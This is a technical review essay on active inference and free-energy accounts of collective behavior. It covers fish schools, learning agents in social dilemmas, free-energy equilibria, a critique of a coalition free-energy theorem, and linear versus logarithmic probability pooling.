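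A system can have more than one consistent interpretation. Suppose a device counts coin tosses and has recorded seven heads and four tails. One observer interprets it as estimating a coin's bias from a uniform prior, and attributes to it an estimate of 62% heads. Another interprets it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time, and attributes to it 77% confidence in the first. Both interpretations will remain consistent however many more tosses the device counts. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a system's dynamics alone cannot determine the correct interpretation, though its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might.

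Under their condition, a machine with finitely many states has a nontrivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible. This rules out an exact nontrivial interpretation for any group in which every member might do anything at any moment. An approximate version of the condition could allow more systems, but they left that for later work.

An observer can also easily find a model for any system that does its job. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within some set of acceptable conditions as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently and acting so that its goal stays satisfied. The proof takes a set of joint states of system and environment that the two never leave once they are in it. The system's "belief" in a given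 state is the list of environment states that can accompany that state in the set.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that depend on each new clue. Most systems are somewhere in between. The slot-machine group is fairly close to the doorstop, since its members know the odds from the start and nothing they observe changes what they do. Its fitted model summarizes how consistently the group chooses and involves hardly any inference about the world. The fish school is closer to the detective, because the belief Heins assigns to it changes as the fish enter different water.

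Even a good fit therefore depends heavily on the modeler's choices. Waade and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many possible models, that a modeler can search only the ones they specify, and that a group may not have a suitable model of its environment at all. Heins compared 20 versions of one model, which differed in how strongly they correlated nearby errors and how much error they allowed for. All of them assumed that the school infers a darkness gradient rather than, say, the position of the darkest point.

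### What would count against the fish account

Heins says three findings would count against his model if they occurred under the conditions he tests, with its parameters held fixed: systematic errors in the inferred direction, stated uncertainty that does not track the actual errors, or a failure to predict how the school's movement changes when its sensing, shape or social forces change. The second already counts against the pooled belief in large schools, where it is overconfident. Heins lists this overconfidence as a limitation.

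His existing checks test different parts of the account. In the shuffling test, he rearranged the recorded speeds but left the trajectories unchanged. The test therefore shows what an analyst can learn from the school, but its result would have been the same even if the school did not use that information.

The schools spent about 1.3 times as much time in darkness as chance would predict, and larger schools spent even more. As another check, Heins scored the same trajectories against an unrelated light field. Both the advantage and the effect of size disappeared, so the schools were responding to the darkness around them. The Segway explanation also predicts this, so the result does not favor the Bayesian account over it.

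The link to movement is more distinctive. Heins predicts a school's next heading by combining its previous direction with the inferred gradient, giving the gradient less weight when it is uncertain. The predictions matched the school's actual movement better than shuffled ones did, most clearly in small schools. The predicted headings also accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance across group sizes. However, the 90% figure comes from fitting a straight line to seven group sizes, and Heins had used both results to choose among his 20 versions. He recommends new simulations with everything fixed in advance.

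He also shows that minimizing expected free energy with a preference for darkness could produce a similar rule for weighting the gradient. This holds only under conditions he has not verified, and he added the preference himself, since the simulated fish have no goals.

The most direct test would be whether the school's physical state behaves like a belief. An analyst would first fix a rule for reading a belief from that state. The analyst would then apply the proposed inference to the current belief and compare the result with the belief read from the school after the fish have swum for a moment. If the school performs the inference, the two should roughly agree, including after disturbances that the analyst did not use to build the rule. This resembles the consistency condition of Virgo and colleagues, with some tolerance for error.

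Heins has not run this test, and one obstacle is memory. The program that analyzes the recordings stores the information that his estimates carry from one moment to the next. For the school to make these inferences, something about the fish, perhaps their spacing or headings, would have to store it instead.

A simpler experiment could distinguish the Bayesian account from the mechanical one. A modeler could find moments when two schools have the same inferred gradient and the same difference in speed between their two sides, but different uncertainty, for instance because speeds vary more erratically within each side of one school. If turning depends only on the difference in speed, the two schools should turn equally. Heins's model predicts that the school with the more certain belief will follow the gradient more closely.

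## Active inference agents in social dilemmas

In simulated games, modelers can observe where a group ends up when each member minimizes its own expected free energy. They know what every player prefers because they set the payoffs, whereas with a school of fish they have to guess what the school infers and whether it prefers anything.

### Turning a game into an inference problem

The earlier calculation of the Prisoner's Dilemma in nats used the softmax function to turn payoffs into preferences, and its players had nothing to learn. Players who meet repeatedly can learn how the others tend to behave, and these tendencies become the hidden states. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses the opponent's intention as the hidden state, with an observation model that allows for a player who means to cooperate but defects by accident. The other models below mostly assume that players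 see each other's moves exactly, so they are uncertain only about what the others will do next. The expected free energy of an action u then reduces, up to a constant, to

G(u) = −(expected payoff) − (entropy of the predicted outcome).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the entropy term "salience". It makes an action more attractive when the agent can't predict the result. They add a second kind of curiosity, "novelty", which favors actions that would change the agent's model of how others respond. Curiosity affects the choice only if the agent expects to learn more from some actions than from others.

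In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so an outcome is stable only if exactly one swerves. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is best for both, but hunting hares is safer. The outcome is stable if both hunt the stag or both hunt hares.

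| A player's payoff if | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the other cooperates | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only this player cooperates | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The Chicken column follows the order of payoffs that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state. The two-player matrix they print swaps the 3 and the 2.

### Two identical learners

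In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023) gave two agents the payoffs in the first column. Each agent remembers the last round and learns to predict the other's next move from that round and its own next move. At first it considers both of the other's possible moves equally likely. After each round, it adds a learning rate η to its count for what happened. It looks one round ahead and takes the action with the lower G.

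If both agents have the same learning rate η, they first defect, then alternate between defecting and cooperating, and finally cooperate for good. The first change happens because mutual defection lowers the probability y that an agent assigns to exploiting the other by defecting again. With η = 0.3, y falls from 50% to 13.5% after nine rounds of mutual defection.

| After nine rounds | Expected payoff | Entropy | Sum (−G) |
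|---|---|---|---|
| Defect again | 2.27 | 0.40 | 2.67 |
| Cooperate | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2.69 |

Both agents therefore cooperate in round 10. Expected payoff alone would have led them to defect, because the expected payoff of defecting is 2 + 2y, which is always more than the 2 expected from cooperating. They cooperate because they have no idea how cooperating will turn out, whereas they are fairly sure about defecting. Demekas and colleagues say that their model leaves out information seeking, but its entropy term is the same one that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count as curiosity.

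Neither agent has yet tried defecting after mutual cooperation, so getting 4 seems possible again and both defect in round 11. They then go back and forth between cooperating and defecting until they learn that defecting after mutual cooperation also fails. The result is Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The agents have learned only to cooperate after matching moves. Because they are identical, they never experience a round in which just one of them defects, so their response to such a round is the one they started with.

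Demekas and colleagues derive approximate times for both changes, each inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depends on the payoffs. They state that lasting cooperation begins after 1.5 times as many rounds as the first cooperation, but their equations imply a factor of 3. This is because an agent needs as many disappointments after mutual cooperation as it needed after mutual defection, and these come only every other round while the agents alternate. At η = 0.3, the agents would cooperate in every round from round 28 on. This fits the simulation in the paper, in which round 20 illustrates the alternating phase.

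Each agent ends up expecting the other to match its move, whether it cooperates or defects. These expectations correctly predict what an exact copy will do. But the players move simultaneously, so neither move causes the other, and an agent that defected while the other cooperated would get a payoff of 4 instead of the 2 it expects.

### When one agent learns faster

This coordination breaks down easily. Suppose the agents have learning rates of 0.3 and 0.2. The faster one is ready to cooperate after nine mutual defections, but the slower one needs 13. The faster agent therefore cooperates alone, gets the worst payoff and becomes warier of cooperating, while the slower one learns that defecting is sometimes rewarded. By the same calculation, the faster agent tries again after nine more rounds in which both defect after both defected in the previous round. The slower agent still defects, although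 it would have cooperated if the faster one had waited one more such round.

Lasting cooperation depends on both agents cooperating in the same round at some point. If this doesn't happen early enough, their beliefs change more and more slowly, and they can remain stuck in mutual defection. Demekas and colleagues found that similar learning rates generally make cooperation more likely, but a small change in one rate can decide the outcome. Adding randomness to the agents' choices led to cooperation under more combinations of learning rates, since an accidental move can get a pair out of mutual defection. Both agents have the same preferences and the same kind of model, so a difference in learning speed alone can prevent an outcome that both would prefer.

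### Three players and the ensemble expected free energy

Demekas and colleagues' agents treat each round's joint outcome as a single state, so they hold no separate belief about the opponent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give each agent a separate belief about how likely each opponent is to cooperate. They justify the separation with Markov blankets, arguing that once everyone's previous moves are known, one opponent's internal state gives no further information about another's. The agents combine these beliefs only when they plan, and they don't know each other's payoffs. Each agent waits a random 18 to 30 rounds between updates to its models of how the others respond, so that the agents don't all learn at once.

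The agents play 500 rounds of Chicken, then switch to a Stag Hunt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran 50 trials in each of five conditions, one with two players and four with three. To track a whole group, they average each agent's G over the actions it might take, then sum these averages across agents to get what they call the ensemble-level expected free energy.

In three-player Chicken, a cooperator gets 3 if both others cooperate and 2 otherwise, while a defector gets 4 if both others cooperate and 1 otherwise. The group always settled with one defector and two cooperators. Although every agent chose actions to lower its own expected free energy, the ensemble expected free energy rose as the group settled. In the two-player game, it fell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute the rise to two of the three players having to take the worse action, and call it a case in which a Nash equilibrium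 is not socially optimal.

The equilibrium is not the best outcome, since its payoffs total 8 and full cooperation would give 9. But this does not explain why the ensemble figure rises over time. A rough calculation that omits novelty and starts with all three players choosing at random suggests another reason.

| Three-player Chicken | Total payoff | Total entropy (nats) | Ensemble expected free energy, up to a constant |
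|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 6 | 4.16 | −10.16 |
| One defects, two cooperate | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Everyone cooperates | 9 | 0 | −9 |

The total payoff improves as the players settle, but the ensemble figure gets worse because the players can now predict one another and have nothing left to learn. The same is true with the 3 and the 2 swapped, as in the printed matrix. Even universal cooperation would score worse than random play, so a rise in the ensemble figure is not good evidence that a group has become worse off. The figure is more useful for comparing settled groups, where little uncertainty remains.

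### Steering a group through an easier game

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used three versions of the three-player Stag Hunt. Two hunters are enough to catch the stag in the first, and all three are needed in the second. The third also needs all three, but a player who defects while both others cooperate gets 2 instead of 3. In the final condition, the group played the first version and then the second.

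All three hunters cooperated in every trial when two were enough, but none did when all three were needed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this "somewhat paradoxical", but it makes sense given how much an agent must trust the others before cooperating becomes its better option. This table shows the thresholds for that trust, leaving out curiosity and treating every partner as equally likely to cooperate.

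| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays if each partner cooperates with a probability above | Where the trials ended |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, two needed | 19% | All in cooperation |
| Two players, both needed | 50% | Most in cooperation |
| Three players, all needed, lower payoff for defecting | 58% | Most in defection |
| Three players, all needed | 71% | All in defection |

Fewer groups cooperated in games that required more trust. Their history in Chicken also mattered, because it had given two players a reputation for cooperating and one a reputation for defecting. If the hunt needs all three players, each cooperator expects the defector to spoil it and goes for hares. If it needs only two, the cooperators can ignore the defector, who does best by joining them and getting 4 instead of 3. After some rounds, all three expect each other to cooperate. The group then kept cooperating when it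 moved to the version that needs all three, where other groups had failed.

Passing through the easier game worked better than lowering the payoff for defecting. The easier game changed what the agents expected of each other, and these expectations remained after it ended. Someone still has to choose the sequence of games, though. In the model this means editing the agents' preferences, as Kaufmann and colleagues did when they removed private targets. Outside a simulation, a company might begin with projects that succeed even if one department doesn't contribute. The experiment doesn't show how long the trust would last if one player defected by accident more often.

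### Predicting a partner and caring about one

Agents can also coordinate by predicting what a partner will do. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) had two agents swap places on a nine-cell grid. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route through the center, collided and got stuck. When one of them kept a separate model of the other's beliefs and goals, it predicted the other's route and went around. In a second task, both agents knew of the same apple, and the agent with theory of mind searched elsewhere and found another. In both tasks, only one agent needed theory of mind, and the agents didn't need to communicate. However, their aims were compatible, and in the first task the agent with theory of mind took the longer route.

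Prediction does not help in the same way when the aims conflict. In Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, each agent minimizes

G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other,

where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's expected free energy. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for exploiting the other, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Pairs that learned to predict each other but had λ = 0 never cooperated with each other at the same time. With λ = 0.6 and the same ability to predict, pairs did so in 95% of rounds.

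At λ = 0.3, the dilemma becomes a game of Chicken. An agent values exploiting its partner at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, mutual cooperation at 3, being exploited at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and mutual defection at 1, so it prefers to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. Above λ = 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the other does. At λ = 0.5, each agent minimizes half the pair's total, so aggregate coherence no longer depends on luck or learning, although it does depend on the assumption that one agent's nats are worth as much as the other's.

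Such an agent is also easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 per round. Albarracin and colleagues fixed λ in advance, so the agent could not withdraw its concern. They suggest making λ depend on how much the partner seems to care in return.

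Planning further ahead sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it. Against a partner that copied the agent's last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95% at λ = 0.3. When both agents in a pair had λ = 0.3, having one of them plan three rounds ahead lowered mutual cooperation from about 20% to 14%, because that agent expected little cooperation in return for its own.

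### The same outcomes without free energy

Albarracin and colleagues say that any agent that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes should behave the same way. They see active inference as contributing a common scale on which agents can weigh payoffs, information and a partner's welfare against one another. Other methods would have to add a bonus for exploration separately.

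Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the three phases found by Demekas and colleagues. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two copies of an agent that keeps a running estimate of the long-term payoff of each move in each situation. They proved that, if the initial estimates are suitably optimistic, the copies go from always defecting to the same alternation, and then to Pavlov. The time to each change is again inversely proportional to the learning rate. The proof assumes that the two copies share one set of estimates, but Bertrand and colleagues note that simulations without this assumption still show cooperation most of the time.

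Their theorem doesn't cover the game that Demekas and colleagues used. For that game, it requires a discount factor greater than (4 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 1, and a discount factor has to be below 1. A player who defects once against a Pavlov player gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, so a player who discounts future payoffs at all does better by defecting. The active inference agents keep cooperating because they look only one round ahead and have never seen a lone defection succeed.

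Even agents that learn as theirs do don't always need curiosity to start cooperating. If we replace the payoffs with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 of Albarracin and colleagues and remove the entropy term, a pair with η = 0.3 still begins to cooperate after about ten rounds and goes through the same phases. Before they have tried cooperating, the agents now expect it to yield an average of 1.5, which is more than the 1 they get from mutual defection. In both versions, the agents are optimistic about a move they haven't tried.

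An even simpler model can account for the Stag Hunt results. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, each player assumes that the others will keep choosing each action as often as they have so far, and plays the best response. Such players would also cooperate in the easier game and could continue to cooperate in the harder one. After 500 rounds of Chicken, however, they would need more than 500 rounds of the easier game before the former defector's record made cooperation the best response, unless they gave recent rounds more weight.

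The clearest difference is therefore in games like the one Demekas and colleagues chose, where agents first cooperate only out of curiosity. In these games, the scale of the payoffs determines how much payoff an agent will give up to reduce its uncertainty by one nat. At η = 0.3, the agents first cooperate after nine rounds of defection with the original payoffs, after 15 if we double them, and after six if we halve them. Experimenters could test for this effect by having people play the same game for different stakes. Earlier cooperation at low stakes would fit the prediction, but people who choose more carelessly when little is at stake would also cooperate sooner.

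## Free-energy equilibria

Simulations of social dilemmas show where particular agents end up after learning. An equilibrium is a point where a group could stay, because no member can gain by changing its policy alone. In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, David Hyland and colleagues apply this idea to agents that minimize free energy. They propose studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with what the agents would achieve by minimizing free energy jointly.

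### The path divergence objective

A theory of this kind has to specify what each agent minimizes. *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues, 2024) derives an objective from the resources needed to process information. This objective uses probability distributions over histories, which are complete sequences of states, observations and actions.

The world model Q contains the agent's predictions of what will happen, including what the other players will do, if it follows a given policy. Q⁰ contains its predictions if it simply follows its habits. The preference model P̃ gives each history h a probability proportional to exp(βU(h)), where U is the agent's utility and β measures how rational the agent is. The path divergence objective is

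G = KL[Q ‖ P̃] − E_Q[ln Q⁰] = −β E_Q[U] + KL[Q ‖ Q⁰] + constant.

The agent therefore seeks high utility but incurs a penalty for every departure from habit. This formulation represents habits and preferences as separate distributions, so a player can be accustomed to mutual defection without liking it.

Suppose a commuter drives on 90% of days out of habit and takes the train on the rest, although the train is better by one unit of utility. Minimizing G multiplies the habitual odds of taking the train, 1 to 9, by exp(β). The commuter takes the train 10% of the time with β = 0, which is the habitual rate, 23% with β = 1, and 69% with β = 3.

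The divergence KL[Q ‖ P̃] alone rewards unpredictable outcomes, which led the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations to cooperate out of curiosity. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* compares this type of divergence with expected free energy and finds that both reward learning about hidden states, but the divergence also favors varied observations, which keeps the agent's options open. In the full objective, the habit term cancels the reward for unpredictability if the agent's model of the world stays fixed and only its policy changes. The players below therefore cooperate only if cooperating is the better action or if they fail to choose the better one.

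### Independent and correlated equilibria

A free-energy equilibrium is independent if the players choose their policies without coordinating. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal selects the policies, and no player would do better by ignoring it. "Coarse" means that players must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it.

For example, two drivers meet at a crossing every day. Each gets 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise, and a traffic light picks one of them at random to go. Following the light gives each driver 1, and ignoring it gives 0.5 on average, so following it is an equilibrium for perfectly rational drivers. If the drivers' habit is to go or stop at random, however, coordinated behavior departs from that habit by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Following the light is then an equilibrium only if 0.5β is at least 0.69, so drivers with β below about 1.4 would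 ignore it.

In a game with a single move, the independent equilibria have a simple form. Each player chooses action a with a probability

π(a) ∝ π⁰(a) exp(β × expected utility of a),

where π⁰ is the habitual policy and the expectation is over the other players' policies. If habits favor no action, this is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to fit the choices of imperfectly rational people. As β grows for every player, the cost of departing from habit becomes negligible, and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, or coarse correlated equilibria if there is a signal. Some Nash equilibria are never approached in this way, such as those in which a player always chooses an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

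At least one independent equilibrium always exists in games with a single move. The formula maps each set of policies continuously to another, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set unchanged. The concept comes without a general existence proof for games with several steps and hidden states. If such a game is finite and the players know its rules and forget nothing, a standard argument should still prove that an equilibrium exists, because each player's objective remains convex in the probabilities of its action sequences.

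These results assume that the players know each other's policies and payoffs. They also don't guarantee that learning leads to an equilibrium, since it can cycle instead. Chris Fields and James Glazebrook use the free-energy principle to treat any physical interaction as a game, and they argue that the Nash equilibrium also has undecidability problems.

*Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2012) had already derived the single-move formula without habits. It builds on Wolpert's earlier product distribution theory, which describes a group by the product of its members' separate probability distributions. They suppose that an outside scientist knows only each player's utility function and how much utility the player gets, and they choose the prediction with the most entropy consistent with that knowledge. The result resembles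 the physics of a gas, except that every player has its own energy function and temperature.

### The gap between separate and joint minimization

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1, so if habits favor neither action, each player cooperates in equilibrium with probability 1/(1 + exp(β)). Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other's by 2, so it raises the pair's total by 1. Minimizing the sum of the two objectives therefore gives a cooperation probability of 1/(1 + exp(−β)). At β = 1, the players cooperate 27% of the time when they minimize separately and 73% when they minimize jointly.

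The gap below is the difference in payoff per player between these two solutions, after subtracting the penalty for departing from habit. The Stag Hunt is the two-player version from the simulations, in which each player gets 4 for the stag and 2 for hares.

| β of both players | Gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Gap in the Stag Hunt, best equilibrium | Gap in the Stag Hunt, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
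| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.99 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who choose at random earn an average payoff of 2.5. As players become more rational, their average payoff falls toward 2 because they cooperate by mistake less often.

In the Stag Hunt, the only equilibrium up to β = 2 is for both players to choose at random, since neither can rely on the other enough to prefer the stag. Above 2, both usually hunt the stag in one equilibrium and hares in another. More rationality almost closes the gap in the stag equilibrium and widens it further in the hare equilibrium.

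Economists often measure this kind of loss as a ratio, called the price of anarchy. A difference is a safer measure for free energies, because adding a constant to an agent's free energy changes the ratio but not the agent's behavior.

The problem of adding nats across agents also affects the gap. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has β = 3 and the other has β = 1. If we add their objectives in nats, then at the joint minimum the more rational player cooperates 27% of the time and the other 99%. Their expected payoffs are 3.72 and 1.54, compared with 2.49 and 1.83 when they minimize separately, so joint minimization makes the less rational player worse off. If we divide each objective by the player's β before adding, they cooperate 95% and 73% of the time and get 2.51 and 3.17, so both gain. Adding the rescaled objectives still assumes that the two players' payoffs are comparable.

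### Taxing players into a better equilibrium

Temporarily changing the players' rationality can move them from a bad equilibrium to a good one. Wolpert and colleagues interpret a change in a player's temperature as a change in its tax rate. A proportional tax shrinks the differences between payoffs, which affects choices in the same way as lowering β.

Suppose two players with β = 5 are stuck hunting hares in the Stag Hunt, and the government gradually introduces a tax of 70%. Their effective β falls to 1.5, where the only equilibrium is to choose at random. If the government then removes the tax and the players lean even slightly toward the stag as their effective β passes 2, they can end up hunting it together. Their average pre-tax payoff then rises from 2.00 to 3.97, although the game is the same. If they lean toward hares instead, they return to hunting hares.

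Wolpert and colleagues show that one can sometimes adjust each player's tax rate separately, in small steps that each raise everyone's expected utility, so all players would agree to each one. They also compare three ways of choosing the steps. Under "anarchy" each player sets its own tax rate, under the "market" the players bargain, and under "socialism" each step maximizes the immediate gain in total utility. Anarchy always did worst. The market did best if the players cared enough about the future, and socialism did best in the short term.

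### When all players lower the same function

Each player in these games has its own objective, so in general no single quantity falls whenever a player improves its own position. There is an important exception. In a potential game, some function Φ of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as a player's utility whenever that player alone changes its action. Costs of departing from habit don't disturb this property. Define

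Ψ = −E[Φ] + Σ (1/β_i) KL[π_i ‖ π_i⁰].

If player i alone changes its policy, its own objective G_i changes by β_i times as much as Ψ does. So whenever a player lowers its own objective, Ψ falls too, even if the player knows nothing about Ψ. This requires the players to move one at a time or in small enough steps. Two people who meet in a corridor can keep blocking each other if they both step aside in the same direction at once, even though either step alone would have cleared the way.

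Two players can take turns changing their actions until they are back where they started. Their game has a potential if and only if what they gain and lose by their own moves adds up to zero over every such cycle. Ann and Bob kept changing outfits because she wanted to match him and he wanted to differ from her. Their game fails this test because whoever changes outfits gains at every step, which is also why no energy function could describe their behavior.

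The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. Defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, so Φ is the number of defectors. Both players lower the same function Ψ, and with high β they arrive at mutual defection, where Ψ is close to its minimum. Players who all lower a shared function can therefore reach an outcome that is bad for all of them. Whether the outcome is good for them depends on whether the function also measures how well they are doing.

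A group of agents optimizes a single free energy when all its members have the same utility. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) describes a team in which information about the state of the world passes through several agents, the last of which acts. The shared utility depends only on the state and the final action, and each agent has its own penalty for processing information. Any agent that improves its own step improves the total. The team can still get stuck if an improvement requires two agents to change at once. For example, two colleagues who share files may keep using the worse of two formats because neither gains by switching alone.

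### A free energy over coalitions

In two papers from 2026, Djamel Bouchaffra and colleagues propose a much more general link between individual and collective minimization, which they call the Game-Theoretic Free Energy Principle. They assign an energy E(C) to every coalition C, meaning every subset of the agents, and define the collective free energy of a probability distribution P over coalitions as

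F(P) = Σ P(C) E(C) − H(P)/β,

where H(P) is the entropy of P. The energy of a coalition is the negative of its value. Suppose that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 2 alone, because the other defects, and that the pair is worth 6 together. The pair then creates 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 units that neither player could create alone, which is called its Harsanyi dividend. The Shapley value, a standard measure of each member's contribution, divides this dividend equally and gives each player 3.

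Their first theorem states that F is lowest when P(C) is proportional to exp(−βE(C)). This is correct, but it is a standard result that holds for any energies, including random numbers. It also doesn't describe anything the agents do. F is a function of the distribution over coalitions, while the agents choose beliefs and actions, and neither paper derives a process by which their choices lower F.

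The second theorem is supposed to link the minimum of F to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Its proof in the earlier paper by Bouchaffra and colleagues lacks the step from the coalition's energy to the agent's own, and it defines the error ε with the wrong sign. The most an agent can gain by deviating is the largest *decrease* in its own free energy, but ε measures the largest *increase*, which is the most the agent could harm itself.

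*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete version. It defines a coalition's value as the highest total utility its members can achieve by coordinating. A coalition is drawn from the distribution that minimizes F, its members play their best joint policy, and everyone else plays a fixed default action. Its theorem is that no player can then gain more than N ln 2/β by deviating, where N is the number of players.

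The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the default action is to defect and β = 10. The pair is worth 6 and each player alone is worth 2, so the draw almost always selects the pair, whose best joint policy is to cooperate. According to the theorem, neither player could gain more than 2 ln 2/10, or about 0.14, by deviating, but a player who defects gains 1. Raising β lowers the supposed limit toward zero and leaves the gain at 1.

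The proof fails where it treats a limit on the coalition's total as a limit on each player's utility. When one player defects, the pair's total falls from 6 to 5, as expected from the proof, but the defector gains 1 while the other player loses 2. The step would be valid if all the players had the same utility, because no one could then gain at another's expense.

According to the theorem's converse, the coalitions with the highest value are the Nash equilibria of a cooperative game. But a Nash equilibrium is a list of policies, whereas a coalition is a list of players, so identifying the best coalition doesn't establish whether its members would keep to its plan.

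Therefore, not all the agents have been shown to lower the collective free energy. Its energies are defined as the negative of a cooperative game's values, so they can represent any such game. By contrast, one can check from the players' utilities whether a game has the shared function that makes it a potential game, and many games don't.

### Experiments on precision

The experiments in the two papers instead test whether an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise. Bouchaffra and colleagues argue that agents with imprecise senses infer badly, while agents with very precise senses become overconfident in their own view and ignore other agents.

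The earlier paper reports this pattern in neurons, schools of fish and teams of learning agents. However, all three cases use the same formula for a coalition's value, with different group sizes and one adjustable constant, and the model doesn't simulate the fish swimming. Bouchaffra and colleagues added a penalty for high precision to represent overconfidence, and chose its size to place the peaks for the fish and the learning agents near 2.70 and 2.59. Without the penalty, influence would keep rising with precision, so the results illustrate the assumption rather than test it. For the neurons, the printed formula and constant put the peak at about 3.2, but the paper reports 0.71.

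The later paper uses recorded paths of vehicles at two Swiss roundabouts. The researchers added noise to the positions, then used a simple program to predict each vehicle's next five positions from its last ten. They varied the precision from 0.5 to 5 and estimated each vehicle's contribution to the joint prediction. Contributions peaked at a precision of about 4.1, according to a fitted parabola.

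The researchers then let the agents adjust their own precision. Each agent regularly fits a parabola to its recent precisions and contributions, and moves toward the peak. On the prediction task, this did about as well as fixed precisions of 2 and 5, and better than 0.5. The similar results at 2 and 5 suggest the peak is fairly flat. In a second task, ten simulated vehicles had to follow recorded paths without colliding. The method matched a fixed precision of 4.13 and did better than 0.5 and 5, though with only five runs per method. When they doubled the measurement noise halfway through training, the best precision fell from about 4.1 to 2.5, and the agents' precision followed it. This supports the method, which doesn't depend on the Nash theorem.

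Bouchaffra and colleagues also used Harsanyi dividends to decide how much credit each vehicle should get for the joint prediction. After 30 rounds of training, the prediction error was about 0.08% lower than when all vehicles got equal credit.

Finally, they simulated a flock of 100 agents that align with their neighbors, and varied how precisely the agents perceive their neighbors' headings. A fitted parabola put the most orderly flock at a precision of about 9.15, but a fitted parabola would also peak if order rose with precision and then leveled off. When the researchers compared fixed precisions of 1, 4, 7 and 10 in a flock with increasing noise, the highest did best, and agents that adjusted their own precision also settled near 10. A clear decline in order at much higher precisions would be better evidence that the agents can perceive their neighbors too precisely.

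## Combining agents so that every member gains

A group can be in equilibrium even when every member is unhappy with the result. Unanimous coherence, where every member does better inside the group than alone, is a stronger guarantee. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* examines when agents can achieve this by merging their probability distributions into one.

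### Linear and logarithmic pooling

In the paper, an agent is a distribution that gives preferred outcomes high probability, and its actions are random draws from that distribution. For example, Mia, choosing alone, has noodles for dinner on 90% of evenings, burgers on 7% and salad on 3%. Leo prefers salad to burgers, so he has noodles on 90%, salad on 7% and burgers on 3%. To eat together, they need a single distribution.

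Linear pooling averages the members' probabilities, with weights β_i that sum to one:

P(o) = Σ β_i P_i(o).

This amounts to drawing a member at random and letting that member choose. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, with the weights as exponents, and divides by a constant Z so that the results sum to one:

P(o) = (1/Z) ∏ P_i(o)^β_i.

In the logarithmic pool, any member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the pool as an average of the members' log-odds. Averaging suits evidence that all members share, but with private evidence, like the three lookouts' glimpses of a fox, the members' probabilities should be multiplied without averaging. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits this distinction to Dietrich and List.

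With equal weights, the linear pool for Mia and Leo is 90%, 5% and 5%. The logarithmic pool is 90.8%, 4.6% and 4.6%. This is because the geometric mean of 7% and 3% is 4.6%, below their average of 5%, and rescaling the total to 100% adds most of the missing probability to noodles.

The paper measures a member's welfare by its log score, ln P_i(o), which is the negative of its surprise. What the member gains by joining is

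Δ_i = E_P[ln P_i] − E_P_i[ln P_i] = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL[P ‖ P_i],

where H is entropy. A member therefore gains if the group's choices are more predictable than its own, and by more than the group's distribution diverges from its own. For Mia, entropy falls by 0.0140 nats and the divergence is 0.0084, so she gains 0.0056 nats. Leo gains the same.

### When everyone can gain

Linear pooling can never make every member gain. A mixture of different distributions has more entropy than its components do on average, so the weighted average of H(P_i) − H(P) is negative. Subtracting the divergences lowers it further, so the members' average gain is negative and at least one of them loses.

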